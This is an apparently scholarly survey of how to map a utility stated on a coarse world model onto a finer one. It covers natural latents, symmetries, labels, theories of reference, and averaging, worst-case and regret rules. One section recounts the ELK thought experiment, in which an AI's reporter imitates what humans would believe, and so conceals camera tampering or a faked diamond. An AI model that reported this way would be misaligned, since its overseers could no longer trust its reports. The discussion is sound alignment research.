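A latent that meets both conditions is natural. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is one example. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas, we can estimate the temperature accurately from either region, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of the other.

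Their main theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. The exact version has a short proof for two observables. Let Λ mediate, and let Λ′ be redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent. They are also always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So Λ′ is constant given Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

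If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Naturalness is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they are the same up to a one-to-one relabelling.

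This uniqueness can help with values only if a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if the two observables are independent given some quantity that we can compute from either one alone. For example, two coins that match 90% of the time have no exact natural latent if every combination of heads and tails is possible. The uniqueness also holds only for a given choice of observables.

The kitchen and hall lamps illustrate the second condition. If X₁ is the kitchen switch and X₂ is the kitchen lamp, the natural latent is whether the kitchen is lit. For the hall switch and hall lamp, it is whether the hall is lit, and "low" and "high" merge because the lamp doesn't distinguish them. If X₁ is both switches and X₂ is both lamps, the natural latent has four values, one for each combination of lit and unlit lamps. Alice and Bob will agree on these four combinations, although they could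 match them to the numbers 1 to 4 in 24 ways. But their agreement doesn't settle which lamp someone meant by "the lamp". Wentworth and Lorell similarly point out that two agents who share natural latents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and finds the median of each batch. Unless the bias is near 1/2, the medians will probably agree. The first batch determines its own median, and knowing the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median on average (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

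Predictions that are only nearly the same cause more trouble. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same line of research, considers two agents predicting two strings of a million bits each. One agent is almost certain that the strings are independent, and the other is almost certain that they are identical. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is small compared with a million. But the first agent's natural latent is empty, while the second agent's contains the whole string. A utility that the second agent stated on its latent would have no counterpart in the first agent's.

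The post suggests that the divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness, since the two distributions are intuitively very different. It also offers a partial fix. If both agents construct their latents by redrawing each observable given the others, there is a general bound on the mismatch, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, and the post calls it mediocre. Some commenters doubted that the mismatch was a fault at all, since a small amount of evidence can rightly change how someone models a system. But even a reasonable mismatch is a problem for a utility defined on the latent.

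### What structure can and cannot settle

These proposals share a limit that follows from the argument against de Blanc's requirements. Suppose we score each map using only the structure of the two models, so that changing labels doesn't change the score. If σ is an automorphism of the coarse model, τ and σ∘τ must have the same score, because renaming the coarse states turns one into the other and leaves the model unchanged. The same is true of τ and τ∘σ′ for an automorphism σ′ of the fine model. So no such score can distinguish between the two labellings of the panel or between the signs of V. If people can intervene only on the advertisements, it can't distinguish between the pairings of the voters either.

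Structural rules can remove rival maps that aren't related by a symmetry, such as the XOR map or one of the two lamps. If two finite models have no symmetries, we can always find a rule that leaves exactly one map. For example, we can write each model as a table of numbers, order its states and interventions so that the table comes first numerically among the possible tables, list the valid maps in the same way, and take the first. This rule doesn't depend on the labels, but it gives no reason to think that the chosen map shows what a person values. A criterion that leaves one map therefore still needs a reason to expect that map to be the intended one.

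A rule that prefers the shortest description, for example, selects the kitchen lamp because the hall switch has an extra setting. If the hall switch were a plain on–off switch, the two lamps would be interchangeable and the rule would select neither. The number of settings on the hall switch affects which lamp the rule selects, but it isn't evidence about which lamp anyone wants lit.

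## Choosing a map by labelled cases and known actions

Suppose someone who knows the control panel points to a green signal and tells us that Y is 1. This lets us choose between the two labellings of the panel, which no structural rule could do. The map that sends green to 0 is still exact, but it contradicts what we were told. An anchor is information like this, which comes from outside the two models and fixes part of the map.

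### How many labels it takes

The simplest anchor is a labelled state, meaning a fine state l that we know counts as the coarse state h. Let τ be an exact map with τ(l) = h, and let σ be the permutation of coarse states in an automorphism. The relabelled map σ∘τ sends l to σ(h), so it agrees with the label only if σ(h) = h. One label therefore leaves only the automorphisms that fix h, and several labels leave only those that fix every labelled coarse state.

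A *base* of a permutation group is a set of points that only the identity fixes. If the labelled coarse states form a base, τ is the only one of the maps σ∘τ that agrees with all the labels. The number of labels this takes depends on the symmetry:

- **A mirror symmetry** needs one label, on a state that the mirror moves. In a corridor of five squares, it is no use labelling the middle one.
- **n fully interchangeable states** need n − 1 labels. If two states have no label, we can still swap them. If only one has no label, its place is settled.
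- **Interchangeable variables** often need fewer. If the three voting blocs are interchangeable, there are six permutations, but one labelled state with totals of 5, 12 and 20 is a base. With n binary variables, k labelled states give each variable a string of k digits. These strings can all differ if 2ᵏ ≥ n, so eight interchangeable variables need only three labels.

One label can also determine the sign of a learned linear map when V and −V fit equally well, as long as the labelled state has a non-zero coarse value.

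When no coarse symmetry relates the candidate maps, a label helps us choose between them only if they disagree about the labelled state. For example, "the lamp is lit" distinguishes the kitchen map from the hall map only when exactly one of the lamps is lit. Labels on ordinary inputs therefore can't help with the small neural networks that have many perfect maps, because exact maps to the same algorithm always agree about those inputs. A useful label would have to concern a state in which someone has altered the activations, and it isn't clear who could say whether "A or B" is true in such a state.

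A few labels can replace thousands of observations. When the lever was on the right 51% of the time, we needed about 6,800 observations for a 95% chance of choosing the right labelling. One label from a person who is right 95% of the time gives the same chance. If people are right only 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority of seven labels is enough. But a person who has the convention backwards will give the wrong label every time, so asking that person again doesn't help.

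### Labels for the ranking instead of the map

We can rank outcomes without knowing the whole map, because any remaining symmetry σ with U∘σ = U doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose there are ten interchangeable rooms, and the utility is 1 in room A and 0 in the others. Fixing the map takes nine labels, but fixing the utility takes only one if that label identifies room A. The other nine rooms can still be relabelled in 362,880 ways, none of which changes the utility. If the label identifies room B instead, nine candidates for A remain.

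The four-voter example shows that a label needn't name a complete coarse state. The utility is −|G₁ − G₂|, and there are three possible pairings. If we learn that the two totals are unequal when the vote is (1,1,0,0), the pairing must be 12|34. If we learn that they are equal, 13|24 and 14|23 both remain, and we need another label, for example on (1,0,1,0). These labels don't tell us which pair is G₁, but the utility doesn't depend on that. A label on (1,1,1,0) wouldn't help, because one total is 2 and the other is 1 under every pairing.

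### Sensors, actions and past use

A sensor with fixed readings partially labels every state. In de Blanc's corridor, it ruled out the mirror map. We could go further and define utility entirely on sensor readings. De Blanc notes that this avoids the translation problem, because the possible sequences of readings stay the same when the agent changes its model. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, tries to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc rejects the approach because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. The signal is only a proxy for these effects, and the agent may manipulate it.

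We can also narrow the choice of map by using an action whose meaning we know. If we know that the fine intervention i counts as the coarse intervention j, only automorphisms with ρ(j) = j remain. For example, knowing that moving the lever to the left counts as setting X to 0 rules out the swapped panel map. If we know what every allowed action counts as, the remaining exact maps can disagree only about outcomes, as the three pairings of voters do.

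An action can help us choose a map only if we fix its meaning before we see the result. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that successful science often relies on unstated restrictions on which actions count as a given intervention. Experimental protocols, background knowledge and conventions can enforce these restrictions. For instance, a written protocol for changing the kitchen switch would prevent someone from deciding afterwards that they had really changed the hall switch.

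Past use can also help. If the house had only a kitchen lamp when someone first wrote down a preference about "the lamp", and the hall lamp was added later, this is evidence for the kitchen map. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke defended a related view of names, that a name refers to whatever people first gave it to and later speakers inherit that reference from earlier ones.

But past use doesn't always distinguish the candidates. Until the 1860s, people used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, without knowing they were different. If someone in 1800 valued jade, a modern chemist can't tell from their use of the word whether they would have valued both minerals equally.

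### Putnam and Lewis on fixing reference

Hilary Putnam argued that structure can't determine what words refer to. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he considers the sentence "a cat is on a mat" and defines two new terms, cat* and mat*:

| Circumstances | "Cat*" refers to | "Mat*" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees |
| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats |
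| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks |

"A cat* is on a mat*" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "a cat is on a mat". In the third case both are false, because no cherry is on a quark. So knowing when the whole sentence is true doesn't tell us whether "cat" refers to cats or to cats*. More generally, if we permute all the objects in the world and reinterpret every word to match, every sentence stays true or false as before.

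Putnam's argument allows more freedom than an automorphism does, because it changes the relations along with the objects. This is similar to relabelling a learned coarse model together with its map. When both models are fixed, the argument works only where they have a symmetry.

One reply to Putnam is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". The reply adds another sentence to what we say about the world, and we can reinterpret "cause" along with our other words.

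We can reproduce this exchange on the panel by adding to both models a variable W for what a visitor says, "one" or "zero". In the coarse model, W copies Y. The visitor's words don't break the symmetry, because we can swap 0 and 1 in W as well as in X and Y. The swapped map then sends the spoken word "one" to 0 and is still exact.

David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a causal constraint is a condition the interpretation must actually satisfy, whatever we say about it, and not another sentence that we hold true. Similarly, the anchor τ(l) = h limits which functions can serve as τ, without adding a variable to the coarse model. For this to work, someone has to know what the visitor's "one" stands for. That is easy if we share a language with the visitor, but Putnam's argument matters in practice when a system has to learn what the labels mean along with everything else.

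Lewis also argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit how people use them. This favours a map that reads one coin over a map that reads the XOR of two. It also rules out a map that follows the kitchen lamp until the end of the year and the hall lamp after that, even though it agrees with every label about the kitchen so far. But naturalness doesn't help us choose between two identical lamps or the two ends of a corridor, because neither candidate is more natural than the other.

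A label can break such a tie, and we can use naturalness to decide how to extend labels to new cases. But naturalness is hard to measure. The length of a map's description depends on which variables we start with, whereas Lewis thought of naturalness as a feature of the world, not of our language.

### When the labels cover only easy cases

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where labels fail to extend in the intended way. An AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. As a remedy, the paper proposes training another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the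 room?" using the predictor's internal state.

To analyse this, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The reporter then plays the part of τ, translating the predictor's variables into the human's. People can supply labels for situations simple enough for them to understand. There are two ways to fit those labels:

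- The **direct translator** computes each human variable from the matching parts of the predictor's net. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the reporter looks for the diamond there.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Situation | Human's answer: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
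|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only situations like the first two, both reporters have the same loss, so the labels give no reason to expect one over the other. If people also label the third situation and get it wrong, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistake. If utility is 1 when the diamond is in the room and 0 otherwise, the hidden theft has utility 0 under the direct translator and 1 under the human simulator. A system that chose actions by the second utility would have no reason to avoid such thefts.

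On the panel, one label was enough because the structure carried it over to every other state. No symmetry relates the two reporters, so more labels on easy cases won't separate them. We need either a label on a case where they differ or some other reason to prefer the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to obtain labels for harder cases. A person could operate the vault, tamper with it in a way that would fool other people, and then label the result. These labels would rule out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. Such a reporter would still miss tampering that depends on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but acquiring all of the predictor's knowledge this way might take far more resources than training the predictor did. People could instead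 adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best, but it might have no variable for "diamond", in which case they would no longer know how to label its states.

Another approach is to penalise features that the human simulator is likely to have:

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A translation may be simpler than a full model of human reasoning | A larger predictor may need a more complex translation, while the human model stays the same size |
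| Computation time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be quick on the training questions |
| Using variables that the predictor computes late | The translator doesn't need the final video | It may be clear that a person will be fooled before it is clear whether a theft will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation fits only one predictor | The simulator can recognise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

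They are most hopeful about penalising computation time, because they can't rule out that a well-chosen set of training questions would make simulation too slow.

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *ELK Thought Dump*, a later response, also treats ascribing meaning as the central problem. *ELK prize results*, which covers the center's prize for solutions, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter can vary its answers without translating anything, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the video.

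These are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject a training strategy once they find one plausible case in which it fails, so their report doesn't show how often labels would fail in practice. They also found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a map can fit its training cases and fail elsewhere. The non-linear alignment maps for untrained language models scored 100% on familiar names and poorly on new ones. The researchers could see this failure because they knew the right answers for the new names, but nobody would have the right answer for a perfectly hidden theft. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a later project on the problem, describes the most common way to investigate a model as some variation on asking what it thinks. A human simulator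 would pass such a test whenever its answers matched what the questioner already believed.

### Choosing a map by its purpose

We could also choose the map that best serves what someone wants to do. In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson propose this as a change to causal feature learning, which merges fine-grained states that have the same effects. In their invented example, a person is deciding whether to smoke Marlboro, another brand or nothing. The two brands have slightly different effects on the age of death, so the original method keeps the brands separate. It also merges dying before 50 with dying after 90, because the two outcomes are equally likely whichever choice the person makes.

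Kinney and Watson add the person's utility for each combination of choice and outcome. Their method merges two outcomes only if they have the same utility for every choice, so early and late death stay separate. It groups choices only by whether they have the highest expected utility. With their numbers, Marlboro has an expected utility of about 1,772, other brands 1,729 and not smoking 1,947. The method therefore merges Marlboro with other brands and keeps not smoking separate.

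The merged variable suits someone who can always take the best option. If that option became unavailable, they couldn't use the variable to see that Marlboro was the better of the two that remained. It would also group those two with a far worse choice, such as swallowing poison.

They also applied the method to the data on winds and sea temperatures in the Pacific. The original method had found four wind patterns. With a utility that strongly favoured temperatures near 26°C, the new method found only an extreme version of the westerly pattern associated with El Niño.

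Kinney and Watson consider the objection that this makes the problem trivial, because the algorithm only repeats what the agent cares about and reveals nothing about the system. They reply that the search for coarse states always serves some goal. That is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to build useful variables, but it doesn't help us translate a utility already stated on coarse variables.

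The method needs a utility on fine choices and outcomes. If we already had one, we wouldn't need τ to find out what those outcomes are worth. If we have only the coarse utility U, we have to choose a map before we can compute U∘τ. We could try each candidate in turn, but U∘τ gives the same value to any states that τ merges, so the method would never give us a reason to separate them. Starting with the kitchen map would lead us to distinguish a lit kitchen from a dark one, and starting with the hall map would lead us to do the same for the hall, so each map would appear to serve its purpose perfectly because we had used it to define that purpose.

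### Starting from a known target

In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) avoid this circularity by fixing part of the map in advance. They start with a known function τ₀ that computes a target Y from the fine variables, then learn a few coarse causes that explain how interventions affect Y. Their interventions are shifts, which add a number to a variable and leave its usual causes in place. They minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the translated fine distribution and the coarse model's prediction.

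They prove that there is exactly one linear reduction with a single cause and zero error, up to multiplication by a constant, when:

- the fine model is linear with independent normal noise;
- the variables that make up the target don't influence the candidate causes;
- the interventions cover no change at all and are varied enough to separate the effects of shifting each candidate variable.

In the example, X₁ causes X₂, X₂ causes X₃ and X₃ causes the target X₄, with every coefficient equal to 1. The coarse cause is Z = X₃. Shifting any of the first three variables moves Z by the same amount, so the coarse intervention is the sum of the three shifts.

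The third condition matters because we can use either X₂ or X₃ as the cause if nobody ever shifts X₃. Both exactly predict the effects of shifting X₁ and X₂, and the extra noise between X₂ and the target becomes part of the coarse model's noise. A utility that depends on Z could then rank fine states differently under the two maps.

Even when the theorem applies, the constant can be negative, so Z = −X₃ is as valid as Z = X₃, with the sign of its effect on Y reversed. This makes no difference to someone who values Y, because τ₀ fixes what Y means, but the two versions give opposite rankings for someone who values Z. We can choose the sign by requiring Z to increase Y, the known target.

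The signs vary in practice. Kekić and colleagues simulated four masses joined by springs, with the speed of their centre of mass along a diagonal as the target. The method correctly found two causes, one for vertical motion and one for horizontal motion, and learned roughly Y = −0.226Z₁ + 0.220Z₂. Upward motion and motion to the right both add to the target, so the negative coefficient means that Z₁ increases when the masses move downwards. Someone who read Z₁ as "upward motion" and increased it would get downward motion. The theorem also assumes that the effects of different causal paths don't cancel out. When there are several causes, it leaves their order open, so a utility on "the first cause" needs another way to identify which cause that is.

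### Choosing the map with the welcome verdict

If several maps remain, the convenience of a map's recommendation is not evidence that it is the right map. Suppose someone wants "the lamp" lit, and the hall switch is within reach but the kitchen switch is not. They might decide that they meant the hall lamp. The shorter distance can be a good reason to use the hall switch, but it isn't evidence about which lamp they wanted lit.

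If people may choose a new map for each outcome, the stated utility can lose most of its content. Suppose the utility is −|G₁ − G₂|. Whenever two people vote yes and two vote no, at least two of the three pairings give equal totals, so someone who always picks the most favourable pairing will value every such vote at 0, the best possible value, and will never find a completely divided vote. Sofia makes the same mistake in the dialogue by Jørgensen and colleagues when she judges an intervention by its result.

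Someone's reaction to what a map implies can still be evidence about what they meant. Suppose we tell the homeowner that, under the hall map, a dark kitchen is as good as a lit one while the hall lamp is on, and they answer that they wanted light to cook by. We learn from this that they care about the kitchen lamp, and we would learn it even if the kitchen switch were harder to reach. To keep convenience from influencing such judgements, we can ask about particular rooms before working out which action is best under each map.

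## Deciding when several maps remain

Sometimes no label or known action shows which map a person meant, and we have to act anyway. The person may be out of reach, or may never have thought about cases where the maps differ. Suppose the stated utility for the four voters is −|G₁ − G₂|, and nobody can tell us which of the three pairings it refers to. There are four common ways to compare two votes:

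- Average the utilities that the maps give, with some weight on each map.
- Score each vote by the lowest utility that any map gives it.
- Rank one vote above another only if it is at least as good under every map and better under at least one. This is the unanimity rule.
- For each map, work out how far an option falls short of the best one available, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. This is minimax regret.

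In the table, the average gives each pairing equal weight, and regret assumes that the two votes compared are the only options.

| Votes compared | Average | Worst case | Unanimity | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0) | Equal | Equal | No ranking | Equal |
| (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,0) | (1,1,0,0) is better | (1,0,0,0) is better | No ranking | Equal |
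| (1,1,0,0) and (1,1,1,1) | (1,1,1,1) is better | (1,1,1,1) is better | (1,1,1,1) is better | (1,1,1,1) is better |

The rules disagree most about (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,0). The vote (1,1,0,0) is worth −2 under 12|34 and 0 under the other two pairings, while (1,0,0,0) is worth −1 under all three. So (1,1,0,0) has a higher average (−2/3 against −1) but a lower worst case (−2 against −1). Choosing (1,1,0,0) gives a regret of 1 if the pairing is 12|34, and choosing (1,0,0,0) gives a regret of 1 if it isn't.

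All four rules rank the advertising campaigns in the same way, because the pairings agree about their expected utility.

### Averaging and its weights

If each map is weighted by the probability that it is the intended one, the average is the expected value of what the person wanted. The average reflects how much is at stake under each map, and it always gives a ranking.

Averaging is the same as using one random map. If we give weight w₁ to τ₁ and w₂ to τ₂, the fine state x is worth w₁U(τ₁(x)) + w₂U(τ₂(x)), which is also its value under a map that sends x to τ₁(x) with probability w₁ and to τ₂(x) with probability w₂. De Blanc allows such maps, and the best one he found for the corridor splits the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares. The split didn't matter to an agent that wanted to stand at the right end, since both old squares were worth 0. If the agent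 had wanted to stand on the old second square, the new second square would be worth 1 and the middle one 0.503.

Now suppose the rival maps come from the symmetries of the coarse model, and we give them all equal weight. If there are n automorphisms, the average utility of a coarse state y is

Ū(y) = [U(σ₁(y)) + … + U(σₙ(y))] / n.

Ū gives the same value to any two states that a symmetry exchanges, because applying one more automorphism to y only changes the order of the terms. Averaging therefore keeps the part of U that respects the symmetry and removes the rest. On the control panel, U = Y becomes 1/2 everywhere, so the preference for green disappears. If U is instead 2 for a match between lever and signal, plus 1 for a green signal, the average is 2.5 for a match and 0.5 otherwise, so the preference for a match survives.

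Symmetric averaging treats the maps fairly, but it discards everything the person said that depended on the labels. In the earlier example of two interchangeable rooms, an agent that strongly preferred one room would end up with no preference between them.

When no symmetry relates the maps, it is harder to say where the weights come from. De Blanc expects agents to have a probability distribution over several world models, which evidence can change because the models predict different observations. Exact maps to the same coarse model make the same coarse predictions, so observing the system doesn't tell us how to weight them. The figure of 0.503 in the corridor measures how well the two models fit together, and we have no reason to treat it as the probability that a programmer meant one square rather than another.

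Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest a better source of weights for reward functions that people write for robots. They treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted, and interpret it in the situations the designer had in mind. Let w* be the reward the designer really wants and w̃ the one they write down. The probability of writing w̃ is proportional to

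exp(β × the true reward, under w*, of a robot that follows w̃ in those situations),

where β is higher for more careful designers. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. If two candidates would have led to similar behaviour in those situations, the written reward gives little reason to favour either. Someone who only ever pictured rooms where both lamps were lit or both were dark has given us equal evidence for the kitchen map and the hall map, and the weights then depend on the prior.

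If we give every map equal prior weight, the result depends on how we count the maps. Suppose the detailed model of the house also includes the current in the hall wire, and people set only one variable at a time. For the hall lamp, the coarse switch could then be either the hall switch or the hall current. So "the lamp" is the hall lamp in two exact maps and the kitchen lamp in one. With equal weights, a lit hall is worth 2/3 and a lit kitchen 1/3, although we have learned nothing about which lamp anyone wanted.

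Counting each pulled-back utility once, however many maps lead to it, would not prevent double counting. Under another map, "the lamp" corresponds to the hall current, and the resulting utility is slightly different because someone can force the lamp on without any current. The hall would therefore still count twice. In small neural networks, where researchers found thousands of perfect maps, equal weights would favour whichever reading had the most spare neurons to support it.

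### Planning for the worst map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case. They point out that planning with the average reward is the same as planning with a single reward function, so it ignores the uncertainty they worked to represent. In their example, a designer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on terrain maps with grass and dirt, and forgets about lava. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so it is a serious candidate for what she wanted.

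They tested this in a simulated grid world with lava on 5% of the test map. The robot sampled candidate rewards and chose the route with the best worst-case value across them. When it could recognise terrain types directly, it reliably avoided the lava, whereas a robot that took Alice's reward literally often drove through it. The method also helped when the robot saw only 50 raw measurements of each square, with no indicator for lava. It worked less well when Alice had defined her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target before the robot evaluated the square.

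The main argument for the worst-case rule is that some mistakes are much worse than others. If an outcome is disastrous under one map, it may be sensible to avoid that outcome without first settling how likely the map is. But following the rule also means avoiding unfamiliar good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

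The rule can also lead people to change their minds without learning anything about the map. Suppose we can have (1,0,0,0), or a random draw that gives (1,1,0,0), (1,0,1,0) or (1,0,0,1) with equal probability. Under each pairing, exactly one of these three is worth −2, so the draw's expected utility is −2/3 under every map. That is better than the −1 from (1,0,0,0), so we accept the draw. Whichever vote comes up then has a worst case of −2, so we would pay a small fee to exchange it for (1,0,0,0), which we could have had for free at the start.

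A similar problem arises with a series of outcomes. Suppose the three split votes happen one after another. They total −2 under every pairing, while three votes of (1,0,0,0) total −3. If we take the worst map for the whole series, the split votes are better. If we take the worst map separately at each step, the split votes total −6 and are worse, even though no single map gives that total.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried taking the minimum at each step and taking it over the whole route, and found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suspect this was because they used a limited sample of candidate rewards. The step-by-step version only needs each dangerous terrain to be penalised by at least one sampled reward, while the whole-route version needs a single sampled reward that penalises all of them.

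Stuart Armstrong has proposed a softer form of caution. He uses *model splintering* to describe cases where features that occurred together in one model no longer do in another. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, he imagines an AI system that people train by clicking "happy" or "disappointed" after each interaction. Almost everyone who clicks "happy" in the training data also smiles, so the reward could be for clicks or for smiles. These two rewards can differ when a smiling person leaves without clicking, or a bored person clicks at random. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) describes the aim of this work as safely extending a concept defined in one context to a more general one.

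Armstrong suggests that the system could start with an over-cautious rule, such as a smooth minimum, and use a more suitable one as it learns more about people's preferences. A smooth minimum gives extra weight to the maps with the worst results. One common formula for three maps with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ is

−(1/k) ln[(e^(−ku₁) + e^(−ku₂) + e^(−ku₃)) / 3].

The smooth minimum is close to the average when k is close to 0 and close to the minimum when k is very large. For the votes (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,0), the ranking changes at k = ln 2, or about 0.69, with (1,1,0,0) better below that value and (1,0,0,0) better above it. So a smooth minimum doesn't remove the disagreement between averaging and the worst case, because we still have to choose k, and neither the models nor the stated utility determines it.

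### Regret and the available options

Minimax regret doesn't count losses we can't prevent. Suppose the kitchen bulb has burned out, and we can turn the hall lamp on or leave it off. The kitchen will be dark either way, so both options have a worst case of 0, and the worst-case rule gives us no reason to turn on the hall lamp. But leaving it off has a regret of 1 under the hall map, while turning it on has no regret under either map.

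*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies this rule to sequences of decisions for which we know only a set of possible reward functions, much as we know only a set of possible maps. The paper describes a game in which one player chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the reward function under which that policy loses most compared with the best alternative. The answer can be hard to compute because we have to find the best option under each candidate. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) notes that direct computation is often infeasible when there are many possible decisions and utilities.

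The usual objection to minimizing the largest regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. With only (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,0) available, each has a largest regret of 1. Adding (1,0,1,0), which is worth 0 under 12|34, raises the regret of choosing (1,1,0,0) to 2. The new option also has a largest regret of 2, because it is worth −2 under 13|24. The best choice is now (1,0,0,0), whose largest regret is still 1. Adding the new option has broken the tie, even though we don't want it and have no new information about the pairing.

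If a unanimous vote is available, the best possible utility is 0 under every pairing. Regret is then the utility with its sign reversed, so minimax regret ranks the options the same way as worst-case utility. Someone who uses regret therefore has to list the options first and should be suspicious of a list someone else drew up.

### Comparing utilities across maps

Philosophers face a similar choice when they are unsure which moral theory is true. One theory might count lives saved and another might count broken promises, and there may be no fact about how many broken promises are as bad as one death. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend averaging the theories' valuations where such comparisons are possible and using methods related to voting otherwise.

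Maps are easier to compare because they all apply the same U. A completely divided vote is worth −2 whichever pairing makes it divided. Adding 10 to U or doubling it changes the values under every map in the same way, so each of the four rules still gives the same ranking as before.

The robot's candidate rewards don't have this advantage. Suppose one candidate values two actions at 5 and 4, and another values them at 1 and 2. The first action has a worst case of 1 and the second a worst case of 2, so we choose the second. Now add 10 to both values under the second candidate. The second action still scores higher under that candidate, but the worst cases become 5 and 4, so we choose the first action.

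Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore need a reference point that all the candidates share. They tried giving the starting state the same value under every candidate, doing the same for the average result in the training environments, and adjusting for the total reward available. Using the average training result worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the training and test environments being similar.

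If several maps are exact and each maps doing nothing in the fine model to doing nothing in the coarse one, then doing nothing has the same expected utility under all of them and can serve as a reference point. In the house with two lamps, for example, its expected utility is 0.5 under both maps. Under approximate maps, the expected utility of doing nothing may differ slightly, by an amount that depends on the maps' errors.

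The advantage disappears if the remaining maps lead to different coarse models, since someone must then state a separate utility for each. It is also weaker if the person stated only a ranking. Someone who says that a smaller difference between the totals is better could mean −|G₁ − G₂| or −(G₁ − G₂)². These rank the coarse states identically, but under the squared version a completely divided vote is worth −4, so (1,1,0,0) averages −4/3. That is below the −1 of (1,0,0,0), which reverses the verdict from averaging. Unanimity and the worst-case rule rank outcomes as before because they use only the order of the values.

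### What it is worth to learn the map

If the person is available, we can ask which lamp they meant before we act. Suppose we can operate only one of the two switches in the house. Turning on the kitchen switch has an expected utility of 1 under the kitchen map and 0.5 under the hall map, and turning the hall switch to high reverses these values. If each map is equally likely to be the intended one, either choice has an expected utility of 0.75. If we ask first, we can choose the right switch and get 1, a gain of 0.25.

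If the kitchen map has probability p, learning which map is right is worth half of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. At p = 0.9, that is only 0.05. If p = 0.5 and the answer is right only 80% of the time, following it gets us 0.9 on average instead of 0.75, so the answer is worth 0.15. If we can turn on both switches, the answer is worth nothing, because both lamps will be lit whichever one the person meant. The maps still disagree about which lamp matters, but this doesn't affect what we should do.

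Learning the pairing also helps with only some ties. Under averaging, (1,1,0,0) ties with both (0,0,1,1) and (1,0,1,0). Learning the pairing doesn't help us choose between (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1), because they have the same utility under every map. But if we have to choose between (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0), it lets us avoid the divided vote, which raises the expected utility from −2/3 to 0.

Armstrong's measure of reward splintering has the same form. Let f(r) be the weight on a candidate reward r, and m(r) the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve if r is the true reward. He uses

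Σ f(r)m(r) − m(Σ f(r)r),

where the sums run over the candidates. The first term is what the system could achieve by serving each candidate separately, and the second is what it can achieve by serving their weighted mixture. In the house, this is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) − 0.75 = 0.25. When the weights sum to 1, the measure is therefore the expected value of learning which reward is meant. Armstrong proposes that a system should recognise that its reward has splintered once the measure passes a threshold, and then become more cautious or ask for advice. His weights are higher for rewards that are simple and fit the labelled data, so they also depend on how we measure simplicity.

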